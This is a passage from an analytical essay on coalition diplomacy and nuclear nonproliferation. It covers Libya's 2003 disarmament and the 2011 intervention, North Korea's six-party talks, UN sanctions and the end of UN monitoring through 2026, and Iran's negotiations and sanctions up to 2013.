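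The United States had wanted such a network partly because of an embarrassment in December 2002, when Spanish sailors boarded a ship in the Arabian Sea and found North Korean missiles bound for Yemen. Washington let the ship sail on because no law allowed anyone to seize the cargo. On the high seas, normally only the country whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. Other navies may board it for a few reasons, such as piracy, slave trading or lack of nationality, but not merely because it carries weapons technology.

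Critics, notably China, therefore doubted that the initiative was lawful and feared that a self-chosen group would stop other countries' ships without consent. Its members replied that they had promised to act only within existing law. The United States later signed agreements with Liberia, Panama and other countries with large shipping registers to speed up their consent. The problem did not arise at Taranto because the ship was in an Italian port. The case shows how useful shared intelligence and a cooperative port can be, but it does not settle what a coalition may do at sea.

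### Why Libya agreed

American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, when the agreement was almost complete. Qaddafi proposed a delay and asked again whether the United States would try to overthrow him. Blair reassured him in a half-hour telephone call. On 19 December Libya announced that it would end its nuclear programme, destroy its chemical weapons and longer-range missiles, and admit inspectors.

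Libya had already revealed the most secret parts of its programme when Saddam was captured, five days before the announcement. Vice President Dick Cheney often pointed to this timing, but Pauly notes that the capture nearly stopped the deal. Libyan officials had also raised the subject in 1992 and 1999. The invasion of Iraq may have hurried Qaddafi, and it made American threats more believable. He was plainly afraid, but fear by itself had led him to keep the programme.

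Sanctions gave Qaddafi another reason to disarm. American companies had built much of Libya's oil industry, and under sanctions Libyan engineers were searching junkyards for spare parts. In 2003 Libya produced half as much oil as it had at its peak in the 1970s. But the country had become less desperate, because higher prices had raised its yearly oil income from under $6 billion in 1998 to almost $12 billion between 2000 and 2003. The UN had suspended its sanctions more than four years earlier, so the pressure on the economy in 2003 came mainly from the United States. Jentleson and Whytock argue that officials who wanted foreign investment had gained influence over Qaddafi, who sided with them in 1998.

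The programme was also in poor condition. Libya received parts for a uranium-conversion plant in 1986 without assembly instructions and did not put it together until 1998. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer describes a series of projects that collapsed because the Libyan state was too weak to run them. Some officials told her that they had given up very little and got a lot in return. But Saif al-Islam and the programme's director thought in 2003 that Libya had been five years from a bomb. Their estimate was unrealistic, but if Qaddafi shared it, he believed he was giving up something valuable.

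The promise not to seek regime change best explains why Libya agreed to disarm when it did, since Libyan negotiators asked for it at almost every stage. Jentleson and Whytock treat the promise as essential, as does Pauly. However, much of the evidence comes from negotiators who wanted credit for their diplomacy, and the promise worked alongside a serious threat. Only two countries made the promise, and the United States controlled the remaining sanctions. The wider coalition had helped earlier by settling the Lockerbie dispute and supplying intermediaries whom Qaddafi trusted.

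### The intervention of 2011

*One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) called the country a model for ending a nuclear programme without changing the regime. The United States lifted most of its sanctions, restored full diplomatic relations in 2006 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. But when Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, many already regretted the deal. It had brought less investment than they expected, and they resented the suggestion that they had given in for fear of sharing Saddam's fate.

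The Libyans had also asked for a security guarantee and had not received one. Britain went further than the United States in June 2006, when it signed a joint letter with Libya in which the two countries promised not to use force against each other. Saif al-Islam told Braut-Hegghammer that one of his father's greatest worries had been that, if Libya had no nuclear programme, Western powers might one day support a popular uprising against him.

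An uprising began in February 2011, and Qaddafi's forces killed many civilians. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attacks, and the Arab League called for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the Council passed Resolution 1973, which authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Russia and China abstained. Brookings' *An Imperfect Triumph in Libya* credits Arab support with pushing them to let the resolution pass. American, British and French forces attacked two days later, and NATO continued the campaign for seven months. Rebels killed Qaddafi in October.

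Few interventions have had broader international authority, but governments soon disagreed about what the Security Council had authorised. Resolution 1973 did not mention removing Qaddafi. The National Interest's *Why America Lost in Libya* argues that a mission to protect civilians became one to overthrow him. Supporters of the campaign argued that civilians would not be safe while he ruled.

The nuclear agreement played little part in President Obama's decision. Pauly compared the memoirs of officials who attended the meetings and found that only a few junior staff members raised it, warning that Iran and others might conclude that they needed nuclear weapons. William Burns, who had negotiated with Libya and still held a senior post, later wrote that Qaddafi had kept his side of the bargain on weapons and terrorism.

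The intervention was a response to Qaddafi's attacks on his own people, not to a breach of the agreement, and the programme he surrendered might never have produced a bomb. Neither fact would do much to reassure a government deciding whether to disarm. Britain had promised in writing not to use force and then joined the bombing. Russia and China could have vetoed the resolution but did not. Having several guarantors can make a promise safer only if at least one of them is willing to defend it when the others abandon it.

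### What other governments concluded

In 2016 North Korea's state news agency said that Saddam and Qaddafi "could not escape the fate of destruction" after giving up their nuclear programmes, according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, five years before Qaddafi fell, so his fall cannot explain why it built one. But his fall gave North Korea a reason, or at least a convenient argument, for keeping its weapons.

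Iranian hard-liners used the same example in April 2013 to argue against concessions before talks with the P5+1, as Common Dreams (2013) reported. Iran still signed an agreement two years later, so the precedent did not make a deal impossible. In 2018 Bolton, by then national security adviser, recommended Libya as the model for disarming North Korea. North Korea and American analysts criticized the idea, according to the introduction to Tobey's *Intelligence and Policy Community Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2018).

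The intervention also made broad coalitions harder to form. An analyst quoted by Common Dreams said that Russia and China felt deceived over Libya, that this had influenced their position on the war in Syria, and that they were unlikely to approve another humanitarian intervention soon.

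## North Korea: six-party talks and the end of UN monitoring, 2003–2026

No great power defended Libya in 2011, but North Korea has had China as a protector throughout its nuclear dispute. China has been its treaty ally since 1961 and accounts for most of its trade. It also hosted the main talks on North Korea's weapons and voted for ten rounds of UN sanctions. If a friendly member makes a coalition less frightening to its target, North Korea's case should show that effect.

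The dispute escalated when an agreement between North Korea and the United States collapsed. In 1994 North Korea had agreed to freeze its plutonium production at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. In late 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors and in January 2003 announced that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council in February, but China opposed sanctions and the Council took no action.

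### Six governments in Beijing

President George W. Bush wanted to avoid another two-sided deal and to have China, which supplied much of North Korea's food and fuel, share responsibility for a new one. North Korea preferred to deal with Washington alone and asked for a non-aggression treaty. China brought the two together, and in August 2003 the six-party talks opened in Beijing with China, Japan, North Korea, Russia, South Korea and the United States. China chaired the sessions and drafted compromises, while American and North Korean diplomats also met separately.

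All six parties had to agree, so each could hold up a deal over its own concerns. Japan, for example, wanted answers about citizens whom North Korean agents had kidnapped in the 1970s and 1980s, and later refused to pay for fuel aid without progress on the kidnappings.

In a joint statement on 19 September 2005, North Korea committed itself to abandoning its nuclear weapons and programmes and returning to the NPT. The United States affirmed that it did not intend to attack or invade North Korea. The other five countries offered energy aid, and all six agreed to proceed step by step, with each side acting in response to the other. The five agreed only to discuss providing a power reactor "at an appropriate time". The American negotiator, Christopher Hill, said at once that this meant after disarmament. The next day North Korea said that it would not rejoin the treaty until it had the reactor.

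Four days before the joint statement, the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern. It accused the bank of handling the proceeds of North Korean counterfeiting and smuggling, and proposed cutting it off from American banks. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and Macau's authorities took over the bank and froze about 25 million dollars in North Korean accounts. Banks elsewhere began closing North Korean accounts for fear of the same treatment.

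The Treasury had been investigating for years and presented the case as law enforcement. North Korea called it proof of American hostility and refused to discuss its weapons until it got the money back. The talks resumed briefly in November 2005, then stopped for thirteen months. During that time North Korea tested a long-range missile and then, on 9 October 2006, its first nuclear device.

The freeze probably did not cause the test by itself, since North Korea had resumed extracting plutonium in 2003 and declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. But it gave North Korea a good reason to doubt the promises six governments had just made. The spoiler in this case was another department of the negotiator's own government, whereas Pauly's spoilers are usually allies who want more than the negotiator does.

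In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down Yongbyon in return for fuel oil, and Washington agreed to release the money. The transfer took until June because commercial banks refused to handle the funds, even though the Treasury wanted them to. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank finally transferred them to a Russian commercial bank. North Korea closed the reactor the next month and blew up its cooling tower in 2008.

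The talks broke down that December over how inspectors would check North Korea's account of its programme. North Korea walked out in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, and tested a second bomb in May. George Lopez, in the book that Davenport reviews, argues that sanctions are most likely to change behaviour in their first two and a half years. North Korea made its largest retreat within that period, but the oil and the returned money may explain it just as well.

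### Ten resolutions

The Security Council passed ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, all unanimously.

| Resolution | What came before it | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Major weapons, nuclear and missile goods, luxury goods |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Second nuclear test | Almost all remaining arms trade; a Panel of Experts |
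| 2087 (January 2013) | Satellite launch | More people and firms under asset freezes and travel bans |
| 2094 (March 2013) | Third nuclear test | Cash and banking services that could help the weapons programmes |
| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth nuclear test, satellite launch | Coal and iron exports, except for "livelihood" purposes; inspection of all cargo |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth nuclear test | Coal exports above 7.5 million tonnes or about $400 million a year; copper, nickel, silver, zinc |
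| 2356 (June 2017) | Missile tests | More people and firms under asset freezes and travel bans |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Two intercontinental missile tests | All exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth nuclear test | Textile exports; new work permits; refined oil above 2 million barrels a year |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Third intercontinental missile test | Refined oil above 500,000 barrels a year, crude above 4 million; machinery; all workers abroad to return within two years |

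North Korea fired more than 120 ballistic missiles during these years, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group that eleven governments set up in 2024. Until 2016, UN Security Council sanctions mostly targeted the weapons programmes and luxury goods for the elite. The Council banned all coal exports only after the fifth nuclear test and limited oil supplies only after the sixth. Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader since 2011, declared his nuclear force complete on 29 November 2017, more than three weeks before the Council passed its harshest resolution against the country.

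The Council said it could suspend or lift the measures as North Korea complied, but never specified which steps would lead to which relief. Iraq's cease-fire terms had at least made oil exports conditional on disarmament.

### Why China voted for sanctions and weakened them

China shares a border of about 1,400 kilometres with North Korea. Its leaders have feared that an embargo harsh enough to make North Korea disarm might bring down its government instead. Refugees would then cross into China, and a united Korea allied to Washington might put American troops on the Chinese border. China entered the Korean War in 1950 as American-led forces approached that border. A nuclear-armed North Korea is also a problem for Beijing, because it gives Japan and South Korea reasons to move closer to Washington or build nuclear weapons of their own. China therefore voted to punish North Korea's tests but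 tried to keep its economy from collapsing.

In 2006 China insisted that Resolution 1718 include no threat of force. The 2016 resolution exempted coal exports that supported people's livelihoods, as China wanted, and China's coal imports from North Korea rose that year. In September 2017 the United States circulated a draft with a complete oil embargo and an asset freeze on Kim. The version that China and Russia accepted left out both and let crude oil supplies continue at their existing level.

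American pressure on Chinese companies probably made Beijing more willing to vote for sanctions in 2017. That June the Treasury moved against the Bank of Dandong, a Chinese bank near the border, using the same law as in the Macau case. Beijing preferred a UN resolution it had helped to write to American penalties it had no say in. This is an inference from timing, and the nuclear tests, which embarrassed and angered the Chinese government, may also have influenced its votes.

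### Coal, oil and workers

The sanctions initially cut North Korea's trade sharply after 2017. South Korea's trade agency estimated that North Korean exports fell by about 86 per cent in 2018. Later figures for the most important goods come mainly from the Panel of Experts. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) has the latest figures on labour.

| | Before the 2017 bans | Afterwards |
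|---|---|---|
| Coal exports | About 22.5 million tonnes to China in 2016, worth $1.2 billion | About 3.7 million tonnes from January to August 2019 |
| Refined oil imports | About 4.5 million barrels in 2016 | About 1.5 million barrels from January to mid-September 2023 |
| Workers abroad | Nearly 100,000, by an American estimate | 35,600 to 101,280, by MSMT's estimate |

At those rates, coal exports had fallen to about a quarter of their old volume and refined oil imports to about half, although the oil imports were already three times the yearly limit. Labour exports may hardly have shrunk. MSMT estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 of the workers are in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, leaving at most about 1,300 elsewhere. Nearly all of them are therefore in two countries that voted to send them home by December 2019.

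North Korean workers abroad earned 450 to 800 million dollars for their government in 2025, which takes 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), Russia issues student visas to disguise workers, and some of them build military drones in Tatarstan. These ranges are wide because little can be counted directly, and MSMT relies largely on its members' governments for information.

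The losses were heavy enough to make Kim bargain. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift the parts of the 2016 and 2017 resolutions that hurt the civilian economy. President Donald Trump refused because North Korea would have kept its weapons and its other nuclear sites. Economic pressure had produced an offer that China's earlier restraint had not, but North Korea made it only after building the weapons, and only to the United States.

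North Korea has since turned to cybertheft, which customs checks cannot stop. North Korean hackers stole at least 1.65 billion dollars between January and September 2025, including 1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to MSMT findings reported in Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The American government later put the total for 2025 at more than 2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). That is well above what North Korea earned from coal in 2016, although the hackers lose part of what they steal when they convert it into usable money.

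### The end of the Panel of Experts

The Security Council stopped agreeing on North Korea while its sanctions were still in force. In Resolution 2397, the Council had said it would tighten the oil limits if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one in March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States proposed lowering the limits. Thirteen members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. Davenport writes that the two shielded North Korea from further sanctions despite its blatant violations.

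On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution to renew the Panel of Experts, and China abstained. Russia had asked for the sanctions themselves to expire after a year. The panel was also investigating the transfer of North Korean missiles that Russia was firing at Ukraine, which gave Russia a motive to end its work. The panel had worked since June 2009 and issued its last report on 7 March 2024, as a speaker recalled in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation/Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025). Its mandate ended on 30 April. Russia and China used the same method against the Iran panel in 2026.

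The sanctions remain binding, and a committee of Council members still oversees them. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that the committee has no chair because members could not agree on how to share out such posts. The committee still functions to some extent, and on 13 November it amended one entry on its list of sanctioned people and firms, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

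In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and five European countries set up MSMT to do the panel's work outside the UN. It has published three reports:

- **May 2025:** North Korea's shells, missiles and troops for Russia, and the fuel and weapons it received in return, which Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine* summarises.
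- **October 2025:** computer crime and North Koreans who work remotely for foreign technology firms.
- **September 2026:** labourers abroad.

38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the MSMT's second report one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's computer operations. Unlike the panel, the MSMT can publish even if Russia or China objects.

MSMT has less authority, however, because its members are all American allies or close partners. Security Council Report notes that some Council members do not give it the same weight as a body with a UN mandate. North Korea uses this weakness to attack it, calling its work "illegal" in January 2026 (Daily Maverick, *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*) and calling it a "ghost group" in September (Hou 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas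 labor findings*). A UN mandate would not have won North Korea over, since it had also condemned resolutions that China voted for. The loss of the UN mandate matters more in countries that host North Korean workers or ships, which can now treat MSMT's findings as one side's accusations.

Smuggling seems to have become easier. In June 2026 a Seoul human rights group and a British research group said that North Korea's coal and mineral exports had rebounded through a shipping network in China and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026).

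### The position in late 2026

Estimates of the arsenal differ widely. In April 2026 the IAEA's director general spoke of "a few dozen" warheads. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimated about 60 in January, ten more than a year earlier, according to the Seoul newspaper 메트로신문's *北 핵탄두 1년 새 10개 늘어 60개 추정* (2026). In August Trump said 57, and a day later South Korea's defence minister said 80 to 120, according to CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026). Such estimates depend on enrichment plants that outsiders cannot inspect. All the figures are far above the handful of bombs that North Korea could have made during the six-party talks.

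Russia has become a second protector of North Korea. In 2024 the two countries signed a treaty promising to help each other if attacked. In July 2026 their foreign ministers discussed putting it into practice, and the first road bridge between the two countries was nearly complete. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine alleged that Russia was preparing to receive another 30,000 North Korean troops.

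Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and pledged to work against nuclear proliferation, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Trump had hoped Kim might join them. Ha (2026) judges in *Korean Peninsula Update, November 18, 2026* that North Korea probably wanted to restate its nuclear position to China and Russia before the meeting, which suggests it did not take their support for granted. Kim ignored Trump's offer and within days called for more nuclear weapons, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026).

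### Reassurance, or time to finish

China's presence did not visibly reassure North Korea. In 2013 Kim had his uncle Jang Song Thaek, who had managed much of the business with China, executed. In May 2017 the state news agency accused China by name of crossing a red line, and Kim did not meet Xi until March 2018. These events fit the idea that North Korea saw its protector's votes as abandonment better than the idea that it found Beijing's demands easier to accept. However, North Korean archives are closed, and Jang was also a possible rival for power.

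North Korean governments have blamed American "hostile policy" for their weapons for decades. They have used the phrase for military exercises, financial sanctions and criticism of human rights, so they can invoke it to justify almost any decision. In November 2026 Kim complained that Washington was encouraging its allies to acquire nuclear-powered submarines and promising to share nuclear weapons with them, according to Euronews' *North Korea's Kim calls for more warheads in tour of nuclear plants* (2026). He may sincerely fear this, but he made the complaint while ordering more warheads, which he wanted to do anyway.

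Such statements deserve more weight when they contain a demand that others can meet and North Korea then does what it said it would. Its demand for the Banco Delta Asia money meets both conditions, since it shut down its reactor once it had the funds. Kim also stopped testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles during his diplomacy with Trump in 2018 and 2019, though he went on producing material for bombs. Both pauses followed changes in American behaviour, which China could encourage but could not make itself.

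The case that China gave North Korea time is stronger. China's insistence on mild measures delayed the damaging sanctions until the programme was nearly finished, and its trade supplied much of the money North Korea needed in the meantime. But the UN could not have imposed any sanctions without China's votes, and without UN sanctions China might have traded even more freely. Washington also lost several of the years in which North Korea built its first bombs to disputes over the order of concessions and over a Macau bank. Vicic Hajdinjak's undergraduate thesis, *Economic Vulnerability and Nuclear Behavior* (2026), attributes the failure of sanctions to North Korea's closed economy, its repression and its patrons. The first two would also have weakened a purely American embargo.

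Since 2024 North Korea has had less reason to feel encircled than at any time since the Soviet Union collapsed, yet it is still enlarging its arsenal. Easing its isolation has therefore not been enough to produce restraint, although the easing came only after it had built dozens of warheads. Its government would now see disarmament as a loss, and it can cite the fates of Iraq and Libya as reasons to refuse. Protection may still have made a desperate gamble less likely, since North Korea has defence treaties and trade with two nuclear powers and no urgent need to start a war.

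## Iran: the six powers and the 2015 nuclear agreement, 2003–2015

The talks with North Korea broke down while it was making its first bombs. In the same years a different group of powers was negotiating with Iran, which still belonged to the NPT, had no nuclear weapon and denied wanting one. Those talks led to an agreement in 2015, twelve years after the first offer.

### From three governments to six

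In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water reactor at Arak. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type that splits easily. The same machines can enrich uranium to the few per cent that most power reactors need or to the roughly 90 per cent used in bombs.

American troops invaded Iraq seven months later, and President Bush had already named Iran alongside Iraq in his "axis of evil". The Europeans stepped in because they feared the United States would attack Iran next, according to *European Efforts to Solve the Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Programme* (Meier, 2013). In August 2003 the foreign ministers of the E3 (France, Germany and the United Kingdom) wrote to Tehran offering technical cooperation if Iran stopped enrichment and accepted wider inspections. Washington tried to talk them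 out of sending the letter. In October the ministers flew to Tehran, and Iran agreed to suspend its work at Natanz.

The E3 had set out to restrain the United States as well as Iran. But the American threats, which Pauly credits with curtailing Iran's weapons work that year, probably helped the Europeans, because they were offering Iran a way to make an attack less likely.

They had less to offer after that, because some of the benefits Iran wanted, such as membership of the World Trade Organization, depended on American support. In spring 2005 Iran's negotiators, led by Hassan Rouhani, proposed keeping an enrichment plant under close inspection, starting with about 3,000 centrifuges. The E3 and the United States wanted no enrichment at all. That August the hard-liner Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president, and Iran rejected a European counter-offer and resumed converting uranium for enrichment.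 In February 2006 the IAEA Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council.

China, Russia and the United States joined the E3 in 2006, forming the P5+1. In June the six governments offered Iran modern reactors, guaranteed fuel and more trade if it first suspended enrichment. They would review the suspension once other countries trusted Iran's intentions. Iran rejected the offer in August, and a British diplomat later said the main reason was that the offer did not allow enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Adopts More Iran Sanctions* (2008).

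The members had different reasons for taking part. Russia was building Iran's first nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and sold Iran weapons. It did not want an Iranian bomb, but it opposed an American war and any sanctions that would hurt its business. Iran was China's third-largest foreign supplier of crude oil. The International Crisis Group's *The Iran Nuclear Issue* (2010) describes how China delayed and weakened sanctions but did not block them, because it valued its ties with Washington more than those with Tehran. China also thought an Iranian bomb was a distant prospect, and many Chinese analysts blamed American policy for any Iranian wish to have one.

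Germany had no Security Council veto but was one of the six powers because it had been involved in the talks from the start. It had opposed the invasion of Iraq and wanted a settlement without another war. It also sold Iran about 4 billion euros' worth of goods a year, so its companies had much to lose from sanctions, and its cooperation made the sanctions more effective.

Russia and China wanted less from Iran than the United States did, so in Pauly's terms they were partners, and their presence should have made an offer of relief easier to believe.

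### Five resolutions and what was left out of them

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed one resolution that threatened sanctions and four that imposed them.

| Resolution | Vote | Main contents | Softened or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 (July 2006) | 14–1 (Qatar against) | Demand to suspend enrichment by 31 August | Penalties |
| 1737 (December 2006) | 15–0 | Ban on supplying enrichment, heavy-water and missile technology; asset freezes | Oil; a travel ban; equipment for reactors like Bushehr |
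| 1747 (March 2007) | 15–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; asset freeze on Bank Sepah | Arms sales to Iran and new loans, on which the Council only urged restraint |
| 1803 (March 2008) | 14–0, Indonesia abstaining | Travel ban on five people; tighter limits on goods with civilian and nuclear uses | Cargo searches and dealings with two big banks, on which the Council only urged vigilance |
| 1929 (June 2010) | 12–2 (Brazil and Turkey against), Lebanon abstaining | Ban on selling Iran most heavy weapons; ban on work on nuclear-capable missiles; Panel of Experts | Oil; new energy investment; some air-defence missiles |

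Russia insisted from the beginning that the resolutions must not lead to war. Its ambassador told the Council in July 2006 that any further measures would exclude military force, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006). Fox News reported that the European draft of the first sanctions exempted the Bushehr nuclear plant, but that Moscow did not want the text to mention it at all. The final version exempted equipment for all reactors of Bushehr's type without naming the plant. Dawn reported that Russia and China had also blocked sanctions on oil, which brought in 60 to 70 per cent of Iran's foreign currency.

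Russia and China also used their votes to improve the offer to Iran. They agreed to Resolution 1803 only after the other four powers promised to rework the 2006 package of incentives, and Russia's ambassador called the two steps a "package deal". Libya, South Africa and Vietnam objected to cargo searches, so the drafters added that searches must respect national and international law. Formal support for sanctions did not always lead to action, and by March 2008 only about 85 of the 192 UN members had reported on how they were carrying out the first sanctions.

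In 2010 the United States wanted limits on Iran's oil trade, a halt to new energy investment and a complete ban on financial dealings with the Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force with large businesses. It got none of these, according to a news report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the negotiators had removed "paralyzing sanctions" and had taken Russian and Chinese economic interests into account as far as possible (AFP's *'Paralyzing sanctions' purged from Iran draft* (2010)). The arms ban did not cover the S-300 air-defence missiles Russia had agreed to sell Iran, a Russian embassy spokesman told The Washington Times (2010). But after the vote, Russia said the resolution prevented it from delivering them.

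Resolution 1929 was mild and ordered nothing about oil, but its preamble noted a potential connection between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear activities. Governments that wanted to restrict Iran's oil trade could now cite that sentence, and China had little power to stop them. SLDinfo's *The View from Beijing of Iran* (2013) explains that China could veto UN measures but not Western ones, and had to judge whether a mild resolution would hurt its companies less than whatever the West did alone.

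### The Brazilian and Turkish fuel swap

In October 2009 the IAEA proposed a swap to build trust. Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, about three-quarters of its stock, to Russia and France. In return it would receive fuel rods for a research reactor in Tehran that made medical isotopes. The swap would have left Iran with too little uranium to build a bomb quickly. Iran's negotiators agreed in principle, but politicians from several factions attacked the plan, partly to deny Ahmadinejad a success, and Iran backed away.

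Brazil and Turkey, both then elected members of the Security Council, revived the idea of a fuel swap. On 17 May 2010 they signed the Tehran Declaration with Iran, under which Iran would deposit 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in Turkey and receive reactor fuel within a year. President Obama had written to Brazil's president in April that a transfer of that size would build confidence. On 18 May, Washington announced that the six powers had agreed on a draft for new sanctions.

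The deal was now worth less to the six. Iran had kept enriching, so 1,200 kilograms was only about half of its stock. In February it had also begun enriching to 20 per cent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapon grade, and the declaration did not require Iran to stop. Western governments also suspected Iran wanted to delay the vote. France's ambassador said Iran was using the declaration as an alibi.

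But the way the six rejected the deal damaged their claim to speak for the world. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010), the formal reply from France, Russia and the United States arrived only hours before the vote. Turkey's ambassador said this had decided his government's position. Brazil's ambassador complained that the permanent members and Germany had negotiated behind closed doors for a month. Both countries voted against the resolution, so the United States did not get the unanimous vote it wanted.

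### Sanctions outside the United Nations

The United States and the European Union imposed the sanctions that did the most damage to Iran's economy. They did so without a UN mandate, and Russia and China publicly objected.

In July 2010 Congress threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they dealt with blacklisted Iranian banks or the Revolutionary Guard. In December 2011 it extended the threat to banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. Countries could get exemptions, renewable every 180 days, by significantly reducing their purchases of Iranian oil. Japan, India and South Korea did so, and China received its exemption on the day the penalties were due to begin. From February 2013 buyers also had to hold Iran's oil money in their own banks, where Iran could spend it on little except local goods.

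The EU had banned new investment in Iranian oil and gas in July 2010. In January 2012 it agreed to stop buying Iranian oil altogether by 1 July. EU countries had been buying about a fifth of Iran's crude exports. European insurers, who covered most of the world's tankers, had to stop insuring cargoes of Iranian oil, which made it harder to ship Iranian oil to Asia too. In March 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected about 30 Iranian banks on EU orders.

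| | 2011 or Iranian year 2011/12 | After the oil sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil exports, barrels a day | About 2.5 million | About 1.1 million (2013) |
| Crude oil output, barrels a day | About 3.7 million | About 2.7 million (2013) |
| Economic growth | About 3% | About −7% (2012/13) |
| Inflation | About 21% | About 35% (2013/14) |
| Rials to the dollar, open market | About 11,000 (early 2011) | About 35,000 (October 2012) |

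The economy shrank by far more than the 1.9 per cent welfare loss in Chowdhry and colleagues' trade model, which leaves out financial panic and bad government. Ahmadinejad's government had printed money to pay for housing and had replaced cheap fuel with cash payments, which pushed prices up before the oil embargo began. Iran also evaded some sanctions by buying about 6.5 billion dollars' worth of gold from Turkey in 2012, which let it collect payment for its natural gas without using banks. Sanctions were probably still the main cause of the collapse, since oil exports and the rial fell sharply within months of the new measures.

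Much of the pressure on Asian buyers came from American power over banks. But the United States had threatened foreign energy investors with sanctions since 1996 to little effect, because European governments objected and their companies kept trading. According to Millar and colleagues, the UN resolutions gave European states the legal and political authority to join the sanctions. The American secondary sanctions therefore reached full strength only after Europe chose to impose its own.

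### How Iranians read the pressure

Iran's diplomats treated the Security Council as a tool of a few enemies. In December 2006 the ambassador, Javad Zarif, told the Council that its first sanctions recalled its treatment of Iran over six decades (United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006)). He said the Council had taken up Britain's complaint when Iran nationalised its oil, stayed silent when Britain and the United States organised a coup in 1953, and not even called on Iraq to withdraw when it invaded in 1980. Much of this history was accurate, and the grievance explains why a unanimous vote carried less moral weight in Tehran than elsewhere.

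In March 2007 the foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, said that the sponsors had manipulated the IAEA Board and then the Council to give their scheme "a semblance of international legitimacy" (United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007)). Ahmadinejad compared Resolution 1929 to a used handkerchief. These were public performances, but Iran also reduced its cooperation with the IAEA. After its case was referred to the Council, it stopped applying the wider inspection rules it had accepted in 2003, and after Resolution 1747 it withdrew a promise to give the IAEA early notice of new nuclear plants.

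Iran was never completely isolated. Russia finished the Bushehr reactor, China kept buying Iranian oil, and in August 2012 Tehran hosted a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, which had about 120 member states and supported Iran's right to enrich uranium. Unlike North Korea, Iran did not leave the NPT or expel the inspectors. The risk of losing its foreign support may have helped keep Iran cautious, though it may also have preferred to stay just short of a bomb whatever others did.

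Iran also faced more threatening pressure from outside the coalition's diplomacy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists. Israel openly discussed air strikes. In February 2013 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had the final say on foreign policy, said that the Americans were pointing a gun at Iran and asking it to negotiate. He blamed Washington and hardly mentioned the other five governments.

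The public seems to have held much the same view. In a Gallup survey of December 2012, 85 per cent of Iranians said that sanctions had hurt people's livelihoods, but 63 per cent still wanted to continue the nuclear programme. Asked who was most to blame for the sanctions, 47 per cent named the United States, 10 per cent their own government and 7 per cent the United Nations. Respondents may have been careful about what they told strangers on the phone. Even so, after six years of Security Council votes, most people were still not persuaded that the pressure came from the whole world.

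Hossein Mousavian, the spokesman for Rouhani's team, wrote in his 2012 memoir that the E3 could not deliver what they offered as long as Washington refused to accept any enrichment. He argued that this failure discredited the Iranians who had favoured compromise and helped those who said that concessions only invited more demands. He was defending his own record, but the E3 did reject the 2005 proposal and Iran's policy did harden afterwards.

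### The channel through Oman and the 2013 election

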